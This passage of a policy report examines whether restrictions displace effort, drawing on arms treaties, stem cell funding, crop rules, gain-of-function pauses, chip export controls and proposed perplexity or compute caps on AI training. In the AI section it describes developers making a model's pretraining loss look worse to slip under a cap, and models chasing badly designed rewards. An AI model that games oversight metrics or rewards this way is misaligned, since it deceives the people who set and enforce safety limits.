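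The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps to limit arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi Jinping's own statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make cuts first, which may be a small opening for negotiations. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, but that China has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller.

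### How much of the growth was displacement

The four treaties support the claim that effort moves, but to very different degrees.

| Treaty | What states built in the gap | How much the treaty probably caused |
|---|---|---|
| Washington (1922) | Heavy cruisers and converted carriers | The size of the cruisers, some of their number, and the early large carriers |
| Versailles (1919) | Long-range rockets | One reason for a small early research programme |
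| SALT I (1972) | Missiles with several warheads | None of the original American decision, perhaps some of the Soviet deployment |
| New START (2011) | A few new Russian delivery systems, but no large increase in non-strategic warheads | Uncertain, since American missile defences are another explanation |

Effort shifted most where a state could reuse what the treaty had left idle. A shipyard that could no longer build battleships could build cruisers with much the same workers, and could turn a half-finished battlecruiser into a carrier. Germany couldn't simply move its gunmakers into rocketry, because the V-2 needed new engines, new guidance systems and a new testing site.

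Simply comparing arsenals before and after a treaty will usually exaggerate displacement, because negotiators tend not to limit weapons that a powerful signatory already wants. Britain blocked limits on cruisers because it planned to have many. The United States was already deploying MIRVs when it signed an agreement that didn't count them. In both cases, the wish to build the weapon helped create the gap in the agreement, so the gap can't have caused all of the later growth.

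Gaps in arms treaties are hard to close in time. The three largest navies took eight years to agree limits on cruisers, and by then two of them had already built or started all the cruisers the limits would allow them. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign START I, which cut the number of warheads on their long-range missiles, until 1991, 19 years after SALT I. Limits on an unrestricted type of weapon are easiest to agree before any country has a large programme for it, but negotiators may not yet know that the weapon will matter.

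Rivals do look for whatever a treaty leaves open, as critics of selective bans say, but these cases don't support the stronger claim that rivals rebuild elsewhere everything the treaty stopped. Only the Washington treaty has figures good enough for even a rough estimate of the share of effort that moved, and heavy cruisers replaced well under half of the American tonnage scrapped. The American navy's budget also fell sharply, which is hard to explain if the rivalry had just moved to smaller ships.

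## Does effort move? Restrictions on fields of civilian research

Restrictions on civilian research leave better evidence of displacement than arms treaties do. Scientific papers list their authors, the authors' employers and references to earlier work, so anyone can follow a field from year to year and compare it with a similar unrestricted field. The best evidence comes from the American limits on funding for embryonic stem cell research.

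### The American limits on stem cell funding

Stem cells from human embryos can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them useful for studying disease and perhaps for repairing tissue. Scientists destroyed an embryo to start each new cell line, a self-renewing supply of these cells. In the mid-1990s Congress barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos, so James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin relied on money from Geron, a biotechnology company, when he became the first to isolate the cells in 1998.

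On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for research on human embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not for making or studying new ones. States, companies and charities could still pay for either. Scientists who took both federal and private money had to keep separate laboratories. No administration had awarded federal grants for this research before, so Bush's policy was restrictive mainly by comparison with what scientists had expected.

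In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how far the policy held back American scientists. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from a government list of June 2001 and counted how many papers by American and by foreign authors cited them each year. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy restricted only stem cell research, and laboratories couldn't easily switch between the two.

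The general spread of science to other countries could cause American papers to lose ground to foreign ones in both fields, but if they lost more ground in stem cells, the policy probably explains the difference.

| Period | American output relative to foreign output, allowing for the trend in RNA interference |
|---|---|
| 2001 | About 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | About 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | About 29% lower |

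By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. The fall in 2001 came too early for an August announcement to have caused most of it, because a project takes at least six months to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when some scientists apparently held back before they knew what the rules would be.

These figures compare Americans with foreigners, so any displacement abroad makes the American loss look larger. Suppose each group would have written 100 papers without the policy. With it, Americans write 60, and foreigners take up half of the lost work and write 120. American output is then 50% lower than foreign output, though it fell by only 40%. The study therefore shows that the policy had an effect, but it can't show how much of the lost work moved abroad.

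Output fell by about 33% on average at the top 25 American universities and by 46% at other American institutions. The top universities almost fully recovered within a few years, while the others recovered only partly. In interviews, scientists told Furman and colleagues that the limits mattered less where private money was easy to raise. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006.

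American researchers could also continue by working with foreign partners. The number of papers with only American authors fell the most. The number with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001, but the policy had no clear effect on it after that.

### Different counts of the same field

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found that American scientists had contributed to 34% of them. This matched the American share of papers on RNA interference and slightly exceeded the share for other stem cell research. They concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American work.

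The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Only 42 of the papers that Vakili and colleagues counted, about 2% of the total, came out in the five years after Thomson's discovery. Those were the worst years for American scientists, but even a large fall then would barely change the average for the whole period.

The studies also define the field differently. *Differential Impact of Science Policy* (Moon and Cho, 2014) describes an earlier suggestion that American output seems to fall if researchers count papers citing Thomson's discovery, but holds up if they count papers that make or use the cells.

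Moon and Cho divided the field into parts and found that the policy mainly affected the work it targeted. Between 1998–2001 and 2002–2005, the American share of papers on making new cell lines fell from 25% to about 14%, while its share of papers on how the cells develop into other types rose from 25% to about 32%. Britain and China each gained about 17 percentage points in making new lines. Moon and Cho found only 94 papers on making cell lines between 1998 and 2008, so a handful of papers could change a country's share considerably.

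This pattern fits two kinds of displacement. American scientists seem to have turned to related research that the government would still fund, while other countries took over more of the research it wouldn't fund. But China was expanding its science anyway, so some of its gain would probably have come without Bush's policy.

Some governments went further than the United States and made much of this research illegal. Vakili and colleagues grouped together ten countries that had tight rules, including Germany, France and Japan. These countries contributed to 25% of papers on RNA interference but 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Countries with looser rules contributed to 37% of the RNA interference papers and 54% of the stem cell papers.

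These shares do not prove that research moved from strict countries to permissive ones. Suppose the strict countries would have written 25 of every 100 papers but wrote only 10. Their share of the remaining 85 would be about 12%, and everyone else's would rise from 75% to 88%, even if nobody else wrote an extra paper.

Co-authorship is better evidence that work crossed borders. After 2001, American scientists working on human embryonic stem cells co-authored papers with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in strict ones. For American scientists in the other two fields, the ratio was 1.5.

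### State money

Several states funded human stem cell research after the federal government pulled back. In 2004, California voters approved $3 billion over ten years, as Lomax, Hall and Lo (2007) describe in *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research*. State money can't explain how the American recovery began, because no state paid for research projects until December 2005, but it may explain where later work took place. According to Vakili and colleagues, output rose sharply after about 2007 in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never did. California accounted for 30% of American papers.

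However, much of the state money paid for work that Bush's policy already allowed. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* examined 185 studies, published between 2008 and 2011, that California's stem cell agency had helped to fund. In 143 of them, scientists used only older lines that had been eligible for federal money under Bush. Just 42 used any other line, although one of the agency's purposes was to help scientists work with such lines. Even some of those 42 may have had little to do with Bush's limits, because President Barack Obama lifted them in March 2009.

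Scientists had practical reasons to stay with the older cell lines. They knew how these cells behaved, and using the same ones made results easier to compare. If a ban exempts existing materials, much of the field may keep using them even when someone else offers to pay for new ones.

### Whether the limits hastened reprogramming

In November 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan and Thomson's in Wisconsin announced that they had turned ordinary human cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using embryos. The Irish Times column *Bush's stem cell stance thoroughly vindicated* gave Bush credit, and *Discover* magazine later wrote that the restrictions had partly spurred the search for such methods. If so, a selective ban helped produce a substitute without the feature the ban's supporters objected to, much as advocates of differential technological development would hope.

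The history of the discovery doesn't support giving Bush much of the credit. *The Winding Road to Pluripotency* (Yamanaka, 2012) traces the idea to John Gurdon's 1962 experiments on amphibians. Yamanaka set his laboratory's long-term goal in December 1999, according to The Japan Times' *Ethics concerns still rage in face of stem cell breakthroughs* (2012). That was 20 months before Bush's announcement, and Yamanaka was working in Japan, where American funding rules didn't apply.

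But Japan also had strict rules on human embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka told a reporter that he wasn't allowed into the room below his office where his institute kept them, according to Scientific American's *Turning Back the Cellular Clock*. If a restriction made an embryo-free method more attractive to him, it would have been a Japanese one.

Thomson thought the American controversy had delayed the discovery, and CBS News' *Bush And The Stem Cells* quotes his estimate that it set the field back four or five years. Scientists first had to study embryonic cells to learn what they were trying to reproduce. David Scadden, co-director of Harvard's stem cell institute, told Claiborn (2011), in *Federal funding for stem cell research*, that he didn't believe people leaving embryonic work had caused the advances in reprogramming. Both men had reason to oppose the limits, but Thomson was also one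 of the few people who had done both kinds of research.

The limits more plausibly affected how quickly scientists took up reprogramming once it existed. In *Democracy Derived?*, Scott, McCormick and colleagues (2011) found that papers using reprogrammed cells multiplied much faster in their first three years than papers using embryonic cells had. They attribute this partly to the easier rules, but reprogramming was also simpler, and scientists could reuse methods they had developed for embryonic cells.

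Reprogrammed cells also did not replace embryonic cells at first. Of the 2010 papers that Scott and colleagues examined, 161 described research with reprogrammed cells, and 100 of those also involved embryonic cells, often as a standard for comparison. Scott and colleagues warned that cutting funds for embryonic research would therefore harm research on reprogrammed cells too. A ban can slow the development of a substitute if scientists need the banned technology to build or test it.

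### Crop rules that depend on the method

Some regulators of genetically modified crops decide whether to review a new plant based on its traits, such as resistance to a weedkiller. Others decide based on the technique that produced it, which gives developers a reason to create the same trait with another technique.

The European Union's 2001 directive requires a safety assessment and official approval before anyone can plant a genetically modified crop. But it exempts mutation breeding, a method already in use for decades, in which breeders expose seeds or plant cells to radiation or chemicals and look for useful changes. A company that wants a crop to survive a weedkiller can therefore treat thousands of plant cells with a chemical that causes mutations, select the cells that survive the weedkiller, and avoid the review it would face if it inserted a gene.

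In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption from review covers only older methods with a long safety record. These methods can make thousands of random changes to a plant's DNA. Newer gene-editing techniques, which can change a chosen point in the DNA, fell under the full rules and required a review even for a single change.

There is evidence that some work on modified crops left Europe. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing modified crops solely for European farmers. It blamed a lack of acceptance in Europe, which covers hostile customers and politicians as well as the law, so Europe's rules were probably only part of the reason. The thousands of crop varieties that breeders have produced by mutation don't show how much work the rules displaced, because many of them are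 older than the rules.

The EU is now narrowing the gap. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the full rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. The exemption is due to apply only about two years after the law enters into force, so the older rules still govern these plants in 2026.

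Developers will still have a reason to choose one method over another, because under the deal gene-edited plants that tolerate weedkillers don't qualify for the exemption, while plants with the same trait from older mutation breeding remain outside the rules for modified crops.

In the United States, by contrast, the Department of Agriculture reviewed an engineered plant if its developer had used a plant pest (an organism that can harm plants) or DNA from one. This covered most early engineered crops, because developers often inserted genes using *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes plant disease.

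The lawn-care company Scotts had already developed a weedkiller-resistant creeping bentgrass that fell under these rules. The grass spread beyond its test sites in Oregon, and in 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty. Scotts made a new Kentucky bluegrass resistant to the same weedkiller, using only DNA from plants that were not pests. It inserted the genes with a gene gun, which fires DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells. In July 2011 the department concluded that it had no authority to regulate the bluegrass as a plant pest and declined to regulate it as a noxious weed.

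Changing the method meant the grass no longer needed review, but it still resisted weedkiller, the trait that had worried critics. Such a grass can spread and be hard to kill however its developer inserted the gene. In terms of the sum given earlier, the substitute was about as harmful as the original and received less oversight.

Dozens of companies and universities later asked the department to confirm that their plants were also outside the rules. Many of these plants were probably harmless, and some developers would have adopted gene guns or gene editing anyway because those methods worked well. In 2020 the department switched to a system based more on traits, but a federal court struck it down in December 2024, which brought back the plant-pest trigger.

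A rule based on traits would make this kind of switch pointless. But regulators would have to decide in advance which traits are dangerous, whereas they can check fairly easily whether a company used a particular bacterium.

### Gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries governments makes a germ more harmful or better at spreading. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, but an accident or theft could start one.

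In October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, later let ten of them resume. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a case-by-case review of proposals.

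The pause applied only to federally funded research on three groups of viruses. Companies, charities and universities could continue such work with their own money, as could foreign laboratories without American grants. The later review also covered only federally funded work. In 2022 Boston University said it hadn't needed federal permission for a disputed coronavirus experiment because it had paid for the work itself. The NIH looked into the matter because its grants had supported some of the researchers' earlier work.

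There is very little evidence that the pause moved research elsewhere. Twenty-one projects were too few for a statistical comparison like the one Furman and colleagues made for stem cells. Private laboratories may not publish their work, so a lack of papers wouldn't prove that no research had moved to them. Foreign scientists also didn't need researchers to leave America before they could start, since a Chinese team had already published related influenza research in 2013.

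The common claim that the pause sent coronavirus research to Wuhan doesn't fit the timing. The NIH awarded the grant that supported work there, through the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, several months before the pause began, so the pause can't have redirected that money. Officials reviewed the project in 2016 and decided that the pause didn't cover it. That decision is disputed because people disagree about how to define the restricted research.

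President Donald Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 covered dangerous gain-of-function research in general, rather than three named groups of viruses. It suspended federal funding for this research until officials wrote a new policy. It also ended such funding in countries of concern, including China and Iran, and in other countries without adequate oversight.

The order addressed some of the ways this research could move abroad. It told agencies to require institutions that receive federal grants to certify that they don't take part in or fund dangerous research of this kind in other countries. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A university with large federal grants would therefore risk far more than the cost of one project by moving it overseas.

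Research without federal funding remained legal, but the order asked officials to draw up a strategy for overseeing it and to propose legislation if they lacked the authority. Until such rules exist, the threat of losing federal grants does not deter a privately funded company. Few companies may want to do this research, though, because it is expensive, brings little profit and could expose them to enormous liability. The limits on stem cell research were easier to get around because donors and voters were eager to pay for possible cures.

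### The dispute over cryptography research

In December 2026 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it (summarised in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the NSA has since disputed the reports.

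In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer standards that the US government wants everyone to adopt. The companies announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were keeping their methods secret. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, which would make it harder for outsiders to continue the work with those models.

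The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". On this view, a pause would mainly stop the people who report weaknesses to defenders. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the companies that cited the argument in their statement want to continue their research.

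Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, which gives the argument some support. A third laboratory might do the same whether or not the first two paused. That would be independent discovery rather than displacement, but it would still limit what a pause could achieve.

A pause could still be worthwhile if it gave defenders more time. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer. Delaying the next attack by a few months could protect some of them. But a pause might also delay the discovery of a flaw in the newer standards, and defenders would want to find such a flaw before everyone has adopted them.

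It is too early for evidence of displacement. The reports are only days old, the NSA disputes them, and the companies haven't said they stopped any research. If a pause takes effect, the first signs of displacement might be cryptographers leaving the two companies or similar results from laboratories outside the arrangement. Even those could be hard to see, since everyone involved now has a reason to keep such discoveries secret.

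## Does effort move? Limits on one input to AI development

Developers of capable AI models need computing power, data, research ideas and skilled staff, and they train the models in stages. Most current proposals to slow them down would limit a single input or stage. The leading American companies haven't yet agreed to any such limit, so the evidence on displacement has to come from how models improved without one and from American restrictions on chip sales to China.

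### What perplexity measures

After pretraining, developers test how well a model predicts the next fragment of a word in text that was not in its training data. The loss on each fragment is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 90% gives 0.11. The pretraining loss is the average over the whole test.

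Perplexity restates this result as a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments. Lower loss means lower perplexity and better prediction.

After pretraining, developers can make a model far more useful through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. This doesn't change the model's pretraining loss, because developers measure that loss before reinforcement learning begins.

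Both stages use computing power, or compute, and so do the many experiments that researchers run to find better training methods.

### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Each company would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

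Loss is a single number that tracks many abilities at once. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the debate by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the advantages Pachocki sees in it. Models don't reach the top of the scale, as they do on ordinary tests. Falling loss may be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. A company can also measure loss before it starts reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

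OpenAI's figures suggest that the number matters. The company measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began solving open mathematics problems once it reached about 0.76, a fall in perplexity from roughly 2.7 to 2.1.

Pachocki concedes four gaps in the proposal, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss for the AI Futures Project:

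- Companies can't easily compare their losses, since each tests its models on different text and splits words differently.
- A given loss doesn't tell anyone which dangerous tasks a model can do.
- The measure misses improvements made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

The second gap makes it hard to choose where to set a limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Larsen and colleagues are less worried, because they think companies should slow down now, wherever they are on the scale. They also think a third party could assemble a shared set of test data fairly easily.

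Only the third gap matters for displacement. A limit on pretraining loss leaves reinforcement learning unrestricted, much as SALT I capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

### Kaplan's reply

Replying for Anthropic, Kaplan used OpenAI's published losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the original index combines many tests into one scale. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also compared o3 and GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o1.

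| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among companies to stop at a loss of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's separate scale, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

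Kaplan expects companies under such a limit to take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and put it through much more reinforcement learning. They might also move some next-word prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that "that may be a more dangerous path". One reason is that a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores in ways its developers didn't intend.

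A company could also make its model's loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how it adjusts the model near the end of pretraining or by training for a slightly different goal. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose little by doing this. Making a model look worse on a broad capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

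Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example of the same problem. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on such text is infinite however capable it is. Auditors would notice that trick at once. Larsen and colleagues worry more about ambiguous cases, such as a company that starts training its models to predict several fragments at a time. Its engineers might have good technical reasons for the change, but the old measure would no longer fit.

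Kaplan's figures show that developers have another route to more capable models, but not that a limit would push more effort into it. OpenAI built o1 and o3 when it was free to pretrain as much as it liked, and it would presumably have kept investing in reinforcement learning even without a limit.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. If a limit were based on all of these, a company would gain less by shifting effort from one stage of training to another.

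### When pretraining stalled

Something close to a pretraining limit may already have occurred by accident. Don't Worry About the Vase reads OpenAI's chart as showing that pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer.

Progress across the industry didn't slow during these years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and the leading companies' growing focus on reinforcement learning.

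Overall progress can therefore be fast even when one stage of training stalls, which supports Kaplan. But the comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI was still trying to improve its pretraining, whereas a company under a durable limit could move those researchers to other work. Epoch AI's trend also covers every company, including some whose pretraining may have gone better. And reinforcement learning for reasoning was new in 2024, so developers could make large gains quickly, which might be harder now.

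The stall may be partly a measurement error. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes from how it measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this. But it notes that OpenAI admits its test data is small, and that the figures may not account for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

### Ivanov's estimate

Ivanov tried to measure how fast models improve when perplexity stays the same. The study used open-weight models, which anyone can download, because outsiders can test their perplexity directly. It covered 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

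For each model, Ivanov measured the perplexity of the pretrained version and looked up the finished version's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple equation then predicted the score from two things, the loss and the release date:

Predicted score = constant − (a weight × loss) + (6.9 × years)

The equation explained about 90% of the variation in scores. Between two models with the same loss, it predicts that one released a year later will score 6.9 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year in total. The 6.9 points are equal to 52% of that gain, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

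Ivanov concludes that, if the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could "at most halve" the speed of progress. A year under the cap would then produce at least as much progress as six months without it. Ivanov adds that this slowdown may be worth having, and might even be the right amount.

The figure of 6.9 points a year is the rate of progress outside pretraining before anyone had imposed a cap, when developers were dividing their money, chips and researchers between pretraining and everything else. A cap would give them a reason to move some of those resources from pretraining to other work, which could raise the rate.

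The other 6.4 points a year came from better pretraining. The table combines Ivanov's two rates with invented values for the fraction of those 6.4 points that the moved effort would recover, and shows how fast models would improve in each case.

| Lost progress that moved effort recovers | Points a year under the cap | Speed compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 52% |
| A quarter | 8.5 | 64% |
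| Half | 10.1 | 76% |
| All | 13.3 | 100% |

Even if every pretraining researcher moved to reinforcement learning, the company might recover only part of the lost progress, because the staff would know the work less well and extra chips might add less than the first ones did. Progress outside pretraining could also slow if reinforcement learning depends on ever better pretrained models, and a cap could then cut the speed of progress by more than half. Larsen and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent further progress requires better pretraining. They find it plausible that reinforcement learning could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems under the cap.

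Kaplan's figures suggest that the leading companies can improve faster at a fixed loss than Ivanov's models did. Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 points in about eight months with no change in loss, a rate of almost 16 points a year. That is faster than the best open-weight models improved from all sources combined. But Kaplan chose these models to illustrate the problem, they come from the early period of reasoning models, and Anthropic's index isn't identical to Epoch AI's. The rate is therefore weaker evidence of how fast models would improve under a cap than of how fast they can improve in a good year.

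Ivanov also answers Ord's objection that OpenAI's chart measures loss on code, which recent models train on more heavily than older ones did. Ivanov's result was nearly the same whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture of other material.

### Incomplete limits and overhang

Larsen and colleagues think Pachocki's proposal would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development. They argue that the limit is incomplete because it doesn't cover work outside pretraining, but that this doesn't make it harmful. A cap that cuts progress to 52%, or even 76%, of its previous speed still slows the companies down.

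Larsen and colleagues make an exception for crowding out. Companies and governments have limited patience for negotiating, so a weak limit might replace a stronger one they would otherwise have adopted. They think the opposite is more likely, because companies could extend a working standard for pretraining to other kinds of training. Their argument also assumes that the shifted effort isn't much more dangerous than the effort it replaces, which Kaplan disputes.

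They worry more about overhang than incompleteness. A cap on perplexity wouldn't stop researchers from discovering better ways to pretrain, and companies would have a reason to keep looking, because they could use the discoveries as soon as the cap ended. Until then, the unused methods could leak to a company or country outside the agreement. Someone who broke the agreement could also use them to catch up very quickly.

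Suppose a cap lasts for a year, and models improve by 6.9 points instead of 13.3. The companies then lift it, and within six months their models reach the level they would have reached without a cap. During those six months the models improve at about 26 points a year, twice the normal speed. Society has had less capable models for most of the 18 months, but it has much less time to react to each new ability in the last six.

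Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the danger from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained earlier. Companies could avoid the sudden rise by keeping the limit in place or lifting it gradually. The researchers also note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, companies that move computing power away from capability research can later move it back, and companies that delay using a new model have it ready when the delay ends.

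Displacement makes this particular overhang smaller. Larsen and colleagues point out that a bit less unused capability would build up under Pachocki's proposal than under a cap on everything, because later training could continue to improve. A limit that lets effort shift elsewhere slows development less, but it also leaves less catching up to do when it ends.

OpenAI's recent history may be an example of progress accumulating and then appearing all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) says that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had collected and used the greater computing power available by then.

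The effect on capability seems to have been smaller than the effect on loss. 机器之心 cites an analysis by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026. Its capability scores didn't speed up nearly as much. So an overhang in one part of development may produce a smaller jump in what finished models can do. But nobody had imposed a limit on OpenAI, and gw offers the explanation as a hypothesis, so this is weaker evidence than the case AI Impacts looked for and didn't find.

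### Caps on computing power

A cap on computing power restricts an input that inspectors can count more easily than ideas, but developers can get more from the same amount of it. The 2025 study of past algorithmic improvements mentioned earlier catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimated how much computing power each had taken to develop. About half could have been developed under a cap of eight H100 chips. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep twice that many without monitoring.

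Half of the innovations may account for less than half of the progress, because the ones that needed more computing power may also have been the most valuable, and an idea that works in a small experiment can fail in a large model. On the other hand, the researchers behind these innovations weren't working under a cap. A cap would have given them more reason to look for ideas they could test with little computing power, and more than half of the later progress might have been possible within it.

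Developers can also turn to better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the best public methods and the best public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They combined methods and data from different years, such as a 2019 method with 2025 data. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these gains would let a developer match the 2019 result with about one forty-fourth of the computing power.

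Under a cap on training compute, a company can still clean and select data using staff and ordinary computers. But Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions, so the balance between data and design could be different for a frontier model.

The largest companies now seem to have a lot of room under some existing thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 operations to help decide which models count as frontier models. A developer below that level can avoid the duties that apply above it, though neither law bans larger training runs. 机器之心 reports that, according to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, and many used far less.

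Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single training run. A cap at 10^26 would therefore have moved very little of Anthropic's work this year, because little of it would have exceeded the cap. His view isn't evidence that anyone trained smaller models to avoid the laws. Better algorithms had already made smaller runs worthwhile, and Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold to 10^25.

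The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo foresaw part of this problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). He argued that many AI laws assume companies must scale up pretraining to build more capable systems. If companies instead let a finished model spend more time reasoning about each answer, rules tied to the size of pretraining will miss some of the most capable systems.

A cap on a company's total computing power would be harder to escape than a cap on each run. Kaplan says computing power is perhaps still the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing artificial training data. A cap on the total would cover all three. Companies could still use more efficient methods, so governments would have to lower the cap over time to keep the same effect.

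### Chip export controls

American export controls have tested what happens when developers lose access to the best chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, until the United States restricted those chips too a year later.

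DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. Its technical report describes how engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication with other chips. Nvidia had weakened communication between chips to satisfy the controls, and the engineers had to work around this, so it is good evidence that a restriction on hardware shifted some effort into software.

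DeepSeek's overall efficiency is harder to credit to the controls. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each word fragment, which saves computing power on any chip. Researchers at Google and elsewhere had developed designs of this kind years before the controls. Patel and Han's gains also came from public methods and data that began to improve in 2019. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. Amodei supports the controls, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek.

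DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. This suggests that DeepSeek had not fully made up for the chips it could no longer buy. The controls may have made the company more efficient but still left it with less capable models than it could have built with better chips.

Demand also moved to other suppliers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and in October that it had fallen to zero. Huang wants to sell to China, so he has an interest in presenting the controls as helping Chinese rivals such as Huawei.

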